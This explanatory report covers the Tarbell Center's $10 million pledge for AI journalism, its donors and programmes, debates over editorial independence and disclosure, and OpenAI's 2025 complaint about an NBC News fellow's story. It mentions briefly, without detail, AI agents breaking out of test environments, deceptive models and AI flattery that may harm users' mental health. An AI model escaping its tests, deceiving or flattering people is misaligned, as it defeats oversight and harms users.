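# The Tarbell Center's $10 million pledge for AI journalism

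## The pledge in brief and the background to it

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that trains reporters to cover artificial intelligence and pays for some of their work. In October 2026 it pledged to give newsrooms and media ventures $10 million by the end of 2027 for more such coverage. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) broke the news on the site Semafor on 4 October. The next day, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) quoted the center's announcement that it aims to distribute "at least $10 million". The first two grants go to NPR, the US public radio network, for its Power and Influence team, and to *Machine Gods*, a show that the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make with NPR. The center says its purpose is to support journalism that helps society "navigate advanced AI".

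Most of the center's own money comes from donors close to the AI safety movement, above all the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. That movement has firm views on how companies should build AI and how governments should regulate it. The new fund will pay reporters to cover those companies and governments. Its critics and defenders disagree about whether readers can trust the coverage.

### The AI safety movement and its opponents

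The AI safety movement is a loose group of researchers, donors and campaigners who work to prevent advanced AI from causing severe harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon or by slipping out of human control. "AI safety" used to refer more narrowly to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a 2023 guide to Silicon Valley's AI factions. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported that by June 2024 almost everyone in the industry professed to support AI safety but meant different things by it. The head of the OpenAI team charged with limiting harm from advanced AI had just left the company noisily, and critics were arguing that the rush to popularise AI had overtaken the industry's promises to develop it responsibly.

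Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Someone with that aim who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone will think that even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal of money, and effective altruists have become a large source of funds for AI safety work. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a report critical of the center, says they broadly believe that AI could gravely harm or destroy humanity if its developers are careless.

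The two movements overlap without being the same. Effective altruists also spend money on malaria and on farm animals, and plenty of people worry about AI without belonging to the movement. More than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories endorsed the idea of "pacing" the development of the most capable models in July 2026, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since done the same, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

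Accelerationists want AI developed fast and with few restrictions. According to the British magazine Prospect, they believe that AI will save lives and that the present generation therefore owes it to future ones to speed up the research. In their view, delay also harms people, such as patients who die before AI finds a cure. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took the argument furthest in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which accused people who fear the pace of AI, including those who speak of "tech ethics" and "risk management", of embracing a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering.

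By September 2026 the quarrel had turned to money. On 8 September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a series of posts on Twitter that drew 173 million views. Weeks of serious coverage of AI risk followed, and so did a counter-attack. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, among them that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left" and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Many of the accounts alleged that wealthy backers had bought the alarm, whether to promote a left-wing agenda or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. (Costly rules can protect large companies, because smaller rivals struggle to afford them.)

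Johnston traces much of this campaign to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, and concludes that the charge of paid influence applies to the accusers as well as the accused. That conclusion warrants some caution, because Johnston sympathises with the safety side and a keyword search for hostile posts can show who posted heavily but not whether they coordinated. Some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left. Johnston also grants that well-funded groups warning about AI deserve scepticism, and the Tarbell Center's donors fund such groups.

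### Why coverage of AI is contested

A further camp of sceptics, including Gary Marcus and Emily Bender, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have flaws that will keep them from anything like superintelligence. Newton and Roose contrasted these sceptics with the accelerationists and accused both of self-interest, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), a summary of their column. They promised to take warnings from laboratory staff seriously and said they had "always resisted being doomer journalists".

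A safety researcher may therefore see an article about AI agents that break out of a test environment as overdue, while a sceptic sees free advertising for a powerful product and an accelerationist sees lobbying. Agreeing on the choice of subject is no easier. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by reporters whom the center had funded, listing stories on deepfakes, chatbots and self-harm, and data centers' energy use, and observed that many of the reporters' angles were popular with AI safety advocates. But Newton and Roose name deepfakes, chatbots that may harm children and data centers among ordinary people's worries, so a reader cannot tell from an article's subject whether a donor had anything to do with it.

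The public has also begun to pay closer attention. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, the importance people place on AI rose more in a week than it had in the past year, according to Blue Rose Research polling that Johnston cites.

An editor can see a jump like that as a reason to cover AI risk regardless of who funds the coverage, while an accelerationist can see it as the result of years of donor funding. A measure of salience doesn't show why people came to care, so it can't settle the argument.

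### How donors pay for news

Donations pay for a good deal of journalism unrelated to AI. As commercial local papers closed or shrank, nonprofit newsrooms took over some of their work. Foundations are among the largest funders of those newsrooms, and the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) cites an estimate that they have given $11 billion to nonprofit journalism organisations worldwide since 2009. Donors can fund a story in several ways, and each gives them a different kind of influence.

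With **a grant to an outlet**, the donor gives a newsroom a lump sum. Editors can spend general support as they like, but donors often tie the money to a subject. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave $1 million to The Argument, a center-left outlet, for journalism on policies related to abundance, progress and economic growth. The Washington Examiner pointed out that the outlet later published pieces such as "We need to be able to sue AI companies". Tied money shapes coverage even when the donor never sees an article, because it can give a newspaper a team for AI but not one for hospitals. The Tarbell Center's new institutional grants, which go to newsrooms, teams, media ventures and series, are all for coverage of AI.

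Through the Tarbell Fellowship, the center pays journalists to work in other organizations' newsrooms. The fellowship begins with three months of training, followed by a nine-month placement. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows earn more, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page. The center interviews candidates before the newsrooms do, so it has a large say in which people an editor meets. The arrangement is clearly attractive to newsrooms short of money. NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow about a month before it announced major layoffs in October 2025.

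**A grant for one story** covers the cost of a single project. The center calls these reporting grants, and its June 2026 call offered $1,000 to $20,000 each, according to Roush (2026), *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*. Freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world could apply, and the money could cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's own time. One of the call's six subjects was accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The sums are small, but this type of grant can bring the funder closest to the content, because a journalist who applies for money for one story will usually have to describe the story first.

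### Editorial independence, firewalls and disclosure

An invented example helps to separate the terms. The Alder Fund gives money to causes it hopes will make AI safer. It has publicly said that a company called Northgate AI releases its chatbots before testing them properly. The fund also supports a journalism nonprofit that pays the salary of a reporter at a newspaper, the Harbor Daily. In the reporter's second month on the job, two Northgate engineers tell the reporter that the company cut a round of tests short.

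*Editorial independence* means that the reporter and the paper's editors alone decide what to do next. They may publish the story, or drop it because the engineers have no documents. If they find that Northgate tests its products more thoroughly than its rivals, they may print that. They may also investigate the Alder Fund.

A *firewall* is a rule that keeps funders out of decisions about what a newsroom reports. At the Harbor Daily, it would bar both the fund and the nonprofit from suggesting the Northgate story, reading a draft or asking for changes. Newsrooms usually put the rule in writing. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy*, which follows a widely used model, includes the sentence "We maintain a firewall between news coverage decisions and sources of all revenue." The Tarbell Center, like the nonprofit in the example, stands between donors and newsrooms, so it needs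 two firewalls. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the center's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor it has both, one between the donors and the center and the other between the center and the newsrooms.

*Disclosure* means telling readers who paid for a piece of journalism. The Harbor Daily would state beneath the Northgate article that the nonprofit pays the reporter's salary, that the Alder Fund supports the nonprofit and that the fund has criticised Northgate. If the paper leaves out the criticism, the notice is accurate but of little use, because few readers will have heard of the fund. NBC News published a similar notice with a Tarbell fellow's article about OpenAI in autumn 2025.

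Publications disclose conflicts of interest in different places and for different reasons. Transformer, which the center runs, names Coefficient Giving as its primary funder in its *Editorial standards and ethics*. Conflicts can also come from personal relationships. *What was Hard Fork?* (Newton, 2026) opens with a note that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.

The Institute for Nonprofit News, a network of 500 newsrooms, trusts disclosure more than firewalls. The public can't tell whether a firewall blocks influence, according to INN's *Membership Standards*, but anyone can look up a list of donors. INN's members generally name everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year and get no more than 15% of their revenue from anonymous gifts. INN also wants grant agreements to include the independence policy, so that donors accept it when they sign.

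This argument is sound but limited. A donor list alerts the Harbor Daily's readers to a possible motive, but it doesn't show whether the motive had any effect. The Harbor Daily would also like the nonprofit to pay for a second year, so its editor may choose not to pursue a story about the Alder Fund, even though nobody has asked for that. Neither safeguard addresses this pressure, because no one has broken the firewall and the notice under each article is still correct.

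### Main events, 2022 to December 2026

- **2022:** The center's recorded funding begins, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants.
- **October 2024:** The Lenfest Institute, which supports local news, starts a $10 million AI programme for big-city newspapers with backing from OpenAI and Microsoft, as Deck (2024) reported.
- **October to December 2025:** OpenAI complains about NBC News's use of a Tarbell fellow, and a wider dispute over funded reporters follows.
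- **2 June 2026:** Talking Biz News carries the center's call for reporting grants of up to $20,000.
- **8 September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and attacks on the AI safety movement multiply.
- **16 September 2026:** Newton and Roose announce *Machine Gods*.
- **28 September 2026:** News breaks that OpenAI is giving the Lenfest programme another $10 million. Half is cash and half is product credits, meaning free use of the company's software, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*. On the same day the center opens applications for its 2027–28 fellowship.
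- **4 October 2026:** Semafor reports the center's $10 million pledge.
- **October 2026:** *Machine Gods* begins its run.
- **22 November 2026:** Applications for the fellowship close.
- **11 December 2026:** Deadline for newsrooms and media ventures to apply for the current round of institutional grants.

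## 2022 to September 2026: the Tarbell Center's programmes and donors

### Origins and purpose

Cillian Crosson launched the Tarbell Fellowship in 2022. It is named after Ida Tarbell, the American journalist whose investigation of Standard Oil in the early 1900s helped turn the public against the company. Crosson's background was in charities rather than newsrooms. Crosson trained at Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit incubator with roots in effective altruism, and then founded Training for Good in 2021. The fellowship began as one of Training for Good's programmes.

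More than 950 people applied for five places in the Tarbell Center's first class, in 2023, according to *Support early career journalists covering AI by providing training, funding, and placements*, its appeal to donors ahead of the 2024 programme. Three fellows went to Time, one went to Coda and the fifth freelanced with the New Yorker. Not all of them wrote about AI. One expected to cover global development, another nuclear policy, and a third was working on a piece about intimate partner violence. At the time, the organisation described its purpose as helping "impact-focused journalists" with "the most pressing global problems", language that effective altruists tend to use. It decided that from 2024 it would support only fellows covering AI.

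In 2025 the center ran two public appeals that offered the same matching money but made different arguments. The appeal on the donations site Every.org begins with harms people already suffer, such as deepfake nudes, biased algorithms and scams, and then moves to pandemics and human extinction. The appeal on Manifund, a site with many donors from the AI safety movement, begins with bioterrorism, loss of control over AI systems and mass unemployment.

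In its Manifund appeal, the center also suggested what journalists could do about these risks. Where no law applies, reporters could hold companies to their voluntary safety commitments. They could also expose lobbying, as in the fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and recognise early accidents as warnings. The center argued that newsrooms were failing at this partly for lack of money and partly because many journalists doubt that AI could transform society within 20 years. It attributed this doubt to a lack of engagement with the evidence. That explanation assumes that reporters who study the evidence will move closer to the center's view, but the sceptics of large language models have studied it and disagree.

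The center's ambitions grew quickly. Crosson sought $405,000 to cover the 2024 plans, and in its 2025 appeal the center sought another $6.4 million for 2026. In an earlier appeal, the Tarbell Center said it hoped to support 1,000 good stories by 2029 and to become comparable to the Pulitzer Center, a large US funder of reporting. By September 2025, it was aiming for 10,000 stories by 2030.

Crosson is still executive director, and the center had a staff of 12 in October 2026. Its senior people come from both journalism and effective altruism. Leah Harrison, who runs newsroom partnerships, spent two decades at Bloomberg. Sawyer Bernath, the operations director, used to head the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academics. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the center's publication Transformer, was a news editor at The Economist and head of communications at the Center for Effective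 Altruism.

### The fellowship

Applicants for the 2027–28 fellowship take a work test in December 2026 or January 2027, then interview with the center, and then with newsrooms in February and March. In June, the fellows start a full-time remote course with guest lectures and graded assignments, and in August they gather for a week. They work in their newsrooms from September to May, according to the Tarbell Center's timetable. A newsroom and a fellow can agree to extend the placement by a year, and the center has paid for some extensions.

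*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) cites people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, who said that fellows answer to editors there and not to the center. The Verge, which Vox Media owns, treats them much like junior employees. Time had taken four fellows by the end of 2025. Semafor, which published Tani's report, also had a fellow but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

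The fellowship has grown from five people in 2023 to seven in 2024 and 16 in 2025, and the center planned for 20 in 2026, including five senior fellows. Pay has also risen. The Tarbell Center first advertised the 2025 fellowship with a stipend of up to $50,000, but its appeals later that year gave the maximum as $70,000. Roush (2026) published the rates for the next class, and *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026) lists those for 2027–28.

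| Fellowship | Early-career fellows | Senior fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26, as first advertised | up to $50,000 | no separate rate |
| 2026–27 | $60,000–$80,000 | $90,000–$110,000 |
| 2027–28 | $75,000–$120,000 | $115,000–$135,000 |

The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the $50,000 covered the nine months in a newsroom, while the center does not specify what period the new "salaries" cover. It also adjusts them for experience and cost of living. Even so, the lowest rate for 2027–28 is 50% higher than the highest rate initially advertised for 2025, and a senior fellow's salary could attract an established reporter. The center now requires senior fellows to have seven years' experience, up from five.

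The center has also changed how it describes the applicants it wants. Its notice for the 2025 class, which it posted on a discussion forum for effective altruists, described ideal applicants as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". The center wrote that people who want to reduce those risks tend to neglect journalism as a career, and that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards". A year later, the center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* described ideal applicants as "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" and again mentioned policy proposals, but not safety standards. The 2027–28 programme is for journalists and subject-matter experts "interested in covering artificial intelligence".

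By late 2025, the center's website promised to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", the Washington Examiner reported. The new wording fits that promise better than the old, but it does not show whether the center now picks different people. The fellow whose NBC News article led OpenAI to complain was in the 2025 class, recruited with the earliest wording.

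### Reporting grants, residencies and Transformer

*Tarbell Center providing grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2025) says the 2025 round of reporting grants offered $1,000 to $15,000, "and occasionally more". The center wanted investigations of leading AI companies and potential harms, scrutiny of national and international policymaking, and reporting on AI in government and the military. It also asked for explanations of what AI systems and their safeguards can do, and for analysis of trends that might or might not reshape society.

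The maximum had risen to $20,000 by January 2026, when the center called for applications from "experienced journalists" (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*). The June round kept most of the old subjects, added AI's effects on workers and developments in China, and no longer listed "potential harms" separately. The work has to appear in an established outlet, according to a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, so a freelancer has to interest an editor as well as the center.

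By September 2025 the center had funded more than 25 projects in this way. They included an investigation of the defence company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico, MIT Technology Review's work on AI's energy use, and an article in Le Monde on how to evaluate the safety of AI models. Of these three, only the Le Monde article deals with the AI safety movement's main concern. The center planned to double the programme, from about $400,000 in 2025 to $800,000 in 2026.

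The same plan included the center's first institutional grants, a $500,000 pilot in 2026. The October 2026 pledge is 20 times as large.

Residencies give senior writers time to study AI and report on it in depth. The center had supported three residents by September 2025. Yi-Ling Liu, a former China editor at Rest of World, covered Chinese AI. Nathaniel Popper, who had reported on technology for The New York Times, spent six months on research and ideas for future projects, then joined Bloomberg as an editor. The third was Hashim, whose residency became a permanent job running Transformer. The center wanted eight residents a year by 2027, each for six to 12 months.

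Transformer is the only programme that the center publishes itself. It covers the "power and politics" of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, for decision-makers in government and industry. Besides Hashim, its staff page lists an opinion editor, a reporter and a managing editor, Jasper Jackson, who was technology editor at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Transformer had about 6,000 subscribers in September 2025, and the center hoped to reach 40,000.

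Unlike most news outlets, Transformer states its views. Its editors believe there is a "non-negligible chance" that transformative AI is close and a chance that it could endanger society, and they cover AI "through that lens", though they say they don't know how likely this is or when it might happen. They also promise space for opposing opinions and editorial independence from the center and its donors. By contrast, readers of a fellow's article in Time or the Guardian have to rely on those outlets' editors to mention the center.

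### Donors and amounts

Manifund's grants database, Trace, puts the center's receipts from 2022 to 2026 at $25,993,457, from 11 funders.

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven smaller donors | $39,193 | under 1% |

Tallinn co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports projects that build the effective altruism movement. The four largest donors therefore all belong to the same network.

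The total is a good guide to the proportions, but it is incomplete. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology nonprofits, lists several donors missing from the database, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, the Casey & Family Foundation, the Newman Family Charitable Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. Their gifts may well be small. Manifund's records include a payment of $32,000 from about two years ago. Crosson had requested exactly that sum for a pilot to train and edit new writers on AI, and had suggested that ACX Grants might cover it.

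The database also includes money the center no longer has. On 24 September 2026 the center returned the $28,650 it had received through its Manifund appeal. It said this was because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The returned gifts came from six of the 11 funders in the database, so excluding them leaves five funders but barely changes the total.

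The database's $150,000 figure for the Future of Life Institute is consistent with the center's own list, which in late 2025 put the institute's gift between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner. The center gave the same range for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Tallinn's grants before September 2026 total $1.3 million in the database. A grant that arrived after the Examiner's report could explain the difference.

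Coefficient Giving's own pages confirm that the donor, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended an early grant of $575,000 to Training for Good for the fellowship and general operating costs. *Training for Good*, a record from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gives the amount as $999,000 and the date as September 2023. Even the higher amount is less than a twentieth of $23.1 million, the largest figure, so most of that figure depends on Manifund's compilation of public records.

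Open Philanthropy's grant record lists the grant under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", rather than under journalism. The donor evidently hoped that the fellowship would bring more people into work on such risks. A donor with that hope can still leave every story to the editors, but the description supports critics who call the money a means of advancing a cause.

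The center has tried to raise money more widely, with little success. Its Every.org appeal raised $42,428 of a $400,000 goal, even though the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations up to $200,000. For now, the center could not run at near its present scale without Coefficient Giving. It refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, so its critics can identify any large donor.

### Which donors invested in Anthropic

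Critics' more specific complaint about the donors concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the company back groups warning about AI. Tani describes Open Philanthropy as a foundation "with ties to Anthropic". Neither term necessarily means that someone owns shares in the company, and a tie can be a friendship or a former job.

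Anthropic's own announcement of a $124 million funding round in May 2021 is better evidence of ownership. It named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant, so both men were early investors in the company. Open Philanthropy was founded to give away Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, and about 97% of the money in Manifund's database comes from either Open Philanthropy or Tallinn. The announcement did not list Open Philanthropy as an investor, and it does not show how many shares Tallinn and Moskovitz have kept since.

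An investor in Anthropic could gain from reporting that damages OpenAI and lose from reporting on Anthropic, one of the frontier AI companies the center pays journalists to investigate. Tani found that fellows' work included scoops critical of both companies, which is evidence against the idea that the center protects Anthropic. The conflict of interest still exists, and a disclosure that names only Coefficient Giving would omit it.

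### Claimed results and reviews by donors

The center claims to have supported more than 50 journalists. The figure covers 25 fellowship placements, reporting grants for more than 25 projects, and three residencies, so a reporter with one small grant counts the same as a fellow who spent nine months at Bloomberg.

The center also claims that 42% of its full-time fellowship alumni have gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others freelance, have stayed at their host newsrooms on extensions that the center funds, or have left for what it calls "impactful roles outside of journalism". The 42% probably represents five out of 12 people, because the two earlier classes had 12 fellows in total and the 2025 class was just starting its placements when the center published the figure in September 2025.

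Five hires are a respectable result for a new programme, especially when newsrooms are cutting jobs, but they are weak evidence that the fellowship caused the hiring. The center picked its first class from more than 950 applicants, and some of those it chose would have found good jobs anyway. Crosson made a modest forecast before the 2024 class began, giving a 60% chance that at least one in five of its fellows would, five years later, be working at a major newsroom and devoting at least a fifth of their writing to AI.

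The people who have reviewed the center for other donors mostly come from the AI safety movement or close to it, and some gave money themselves. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, recommended a $10,000 donation in September 2025. Several of the center's journalists had interviewed Hobbhahn, who found that they had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than more senior colleagues. Hobbhahn stressed that calling their articles "better" did not mean agreeing with them. This is useful first-hand testimony about accuracy, but it comes from a researcher whose field benefits from the coverage.

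Marcus Abramovitch gave $7,500 despite worrying that the center wanted to grow extremely fast and had not been very cost-effective so far. Abramovitch admitted to having done few calculations. Another commenter on the Manifund appeal, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, called Transformer "critical epistemic infrastructure for the community". Nick Saraev, who gave $1,000, valued public discussion of ideas such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) because it makes people more concerned about them. Saraev's reason resembles the motive that accelerationists attribute to the center, but reporters are not obliged to share a donor's aims.

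Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and publishes a guide to nonprofits, questioned the need for more money more openly than any other reviewer. In November 2025 Mowshowitz was "not sure this is a place we need to do more investment" and wondered whether people who want to report on AI need fellowships at all, since there was already plenty of technology reporting and more every day. Yet Mowshowitz rated the center's funding needs as high, thought the center "pretty unique" and would have been content to see it get a good deal more money.

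Mowshowitz's doubt is about the quantity of AI coverage, but the center bases its case on the kind of reporting newsrooms produce. In its 2025 appeal, it argued that even a committed technology desk will put new models and funding deals ahead of slower subjects, and that few newsrooms can afford long investigations of AI companies or their lobbyists. If so, the more expensive stories can go unwritten even as AI coverage grows. Testing the claim would require comparing what the center's reporters published with what their newsrooms would have run without them.

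## October to December 2025: OpenAI's complaint and the dispute over funded reporters

In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC News that the Tarbell Center paid the reporter and that one of the center's donors, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. NBC News added a disclosure. By December the center's critics were asking whether newsrooms should accept its reporters at all.

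### The subpoenas

OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, during its court case with Elon Musk. Musk helped found OpenAI, now owns a competitor, and accuses it of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. It had also worked on SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Calvin said OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53. Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over any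 documents. It had heard nothing more by 10 October, when Calvin described the episode on X.

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) described a similar visit on 19 August to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. The company instead asked for what he said was, in practice, a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

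OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. Kwon said subpoenas were a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit and delivery by sheriff was standard, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only submitted comments on aligning the bill with other standards.

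OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether their backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI sometimes had very little evidence for its suspicions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the company suspected that one group, CANI, was linked to Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a company named Tesla Place, LLC.

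OpenAI's question about Encode's funding was reasonable, because Encode had joined the argument in Musk's lawsuit. The company's explanation does less to justify requesting every private message about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

### What NBC News reported and what OpenAI disputed

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) covered the separate cases together. At least seven nonprofits told the fellow that the subpoenas were too broad and looked like intimidation. The fellow also included the context that OpenAI relied on. Every subpoena was part of the Musk case, and the company suggested that the groups had some connection to Musk.

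The critics in the story did not all come from the AI safety movement. Judith Bell, of the San Francisco Foundation, said her organisation had criticised OpenAI because of its own interest in philanthropy. Bell argued that OpenAI was in effect one of the largest nonprofits in history and had built up its assets for a charitable purpose. (The foundation shares its initials, SFF, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which does give to the Tarbell Center. They are separate organisations.)

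OpenAI does not appear to have publicly challenged the story's facts. Kwon had already confirmed that OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, and had posted an excerpt that he said contained all the subpoena's requests for documents. He and Calvin disagreed about the motive. Calvin saw an attempt to frighten critics, while Kwon said that this account "makes it sound like something it wasn't".

Other reporters had found much of the same material. The San Francisco Standard wrote about the subpoena to Calvin in September, Goldman's article appeared in Fortune on 10 October, and Field's in The Verge on 20 October. The Verge has hosted Tarbell fellows, and the Tarbell Center now lists Fortune among its partner newsrooms. But Goldman was a Fortune staff reporter who had covered technology for more than a decade, and her article gave the accusation of intimidation as much prominence as the fellow's article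 did.

### The complaint and the missing disclosure

OpenAI complained privately to NBC News, and the public learned of the complaint only when Tani reported it in Semafor on 7 December. By then, NBC News had quietly added a note to the story. OpenAI declined to discuss the complaint with Tani, and people at NBC News would not talk about the fellowship on the record.

The date of the change is not public, but the Washington Examiner described the note in November. According to the Examiner, NBC News told readers that the center paid the fellow's salary and that the Future of Life Institute partly funded the center. Tani's report showed that NBC News had added the note later, after OpenAI prompted it to.

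OpenAI was right on this point. The Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations OpenAI had allegedly tried to silence, had given money to the nonprofit that paid the reporter. Readers should have known this when the story came out. The Civic Tech Field Guide dates the institute's funding to 2024, so NBC News could have found the connection before publishing.

The gift was small, about 1% of the center's receipts in Manifund's database, though the share was larger in 2025, when the center had received less in total. It probably gave the institute little influence over the center, but readers need to know about the gift to judge that for themselves.

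The corrected notice may still have left out the more important donor, Open Philanthropy, which neither the Examiner nor Tani mentions in describing the notice. The Examiner reported that Open Philanthropy, the center's largest funder, had also funded the Future of Life Institute, and that Open Philanthropy's founder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

A firewall can make this sort of mistake more likely, because a fellow who never deals with the center's donors may not know who they are, and the story's editor may not either. The newsroom therefore needs someone to check the people and groups in each article against the center's list of donors.

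The omission is a failure of disclosure and has no bearing on whether the article is accurate. NBC News could add the note without changing its reporting on the number of subpoenas or what OpenAI asked for in them.

### The wider dispute in November and December

The argument over NBC's story became part of a larger one about money and public opinion. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said wealthy effective altruists had built with $1 billion. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and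 called the groups a top-down movement.

Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. This is poor evidence that donors changed American minds, because the two countries also differ in their politics, their media and their experience of new technology, which could also explain the gap.

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt portrayed it. Hundreds of groups can use similar language without coordinating. Adelstein added that wealthy people's belief in a risk is not an argument against the risk being real.

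The Examiner made the case against the center itself. It listed Bloomberg, Time, The Information, the Guardian, NBC News, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times among the outlets that had taken fellows. It named Open Philanthropy and three smaller donors, including the Future of Life Institute, and tied all four to effective altruism. It also reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and reported that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects.

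The Examiner's review has two weaknesses. It gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, so readers cannot tell whether the fellows' choice of subjects was unusual. Its list of worrying angles also included cheating and bigotry in AI models, though Adelstein named cheating and bias among the fears the billionaires do not talk about.

The Examiner acknowledged that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as the rest of an outlet's work, and that a handful described useful applications of AI. It countered that the same fellows often wrote negative pieces too, though one example seems like ordinary AI reporting. The fellow at the South China Morning Post covered a Chinese company's gains in research efficiency from AI and, a few days later, a study suggesting that flattery from AI models could harm mental health.

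Crosson told the Examiner that the center supported "independent journalism from a wide range of perspectives". Crosson told Tani that the center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. OpenAI had not addressed the findings, but it had identified a real gap in what NBC News told readers, which Crosson's statement did not address.

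An executive at an outlet that had worked with the center told Tani that OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Naina Bajekal, communications director of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), said the organization had "no involvement in coverage decisions". Bajekal had been executive editor of Time, one of the fellows' host outlets.

Tani described the dispute as part of a contest in which both camps were courting the press. OpenAI had hired experienced political staff from both parties. Open Philanthropy, bothered by a series of critical articles in Politico, had brought in political communications staff before it changed its name. Tani thought the fellows had produced newsworthy scoops and were hard for financially strained newsrooms to turn down. However, he suggested that with trust in the media at a record low, editors might think twice about reporters paid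 by an organisation with an ideological point of view. He asked a leading thinker on media ethics in nonprofits to comment, but that person had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined.

### The case against funded fellows

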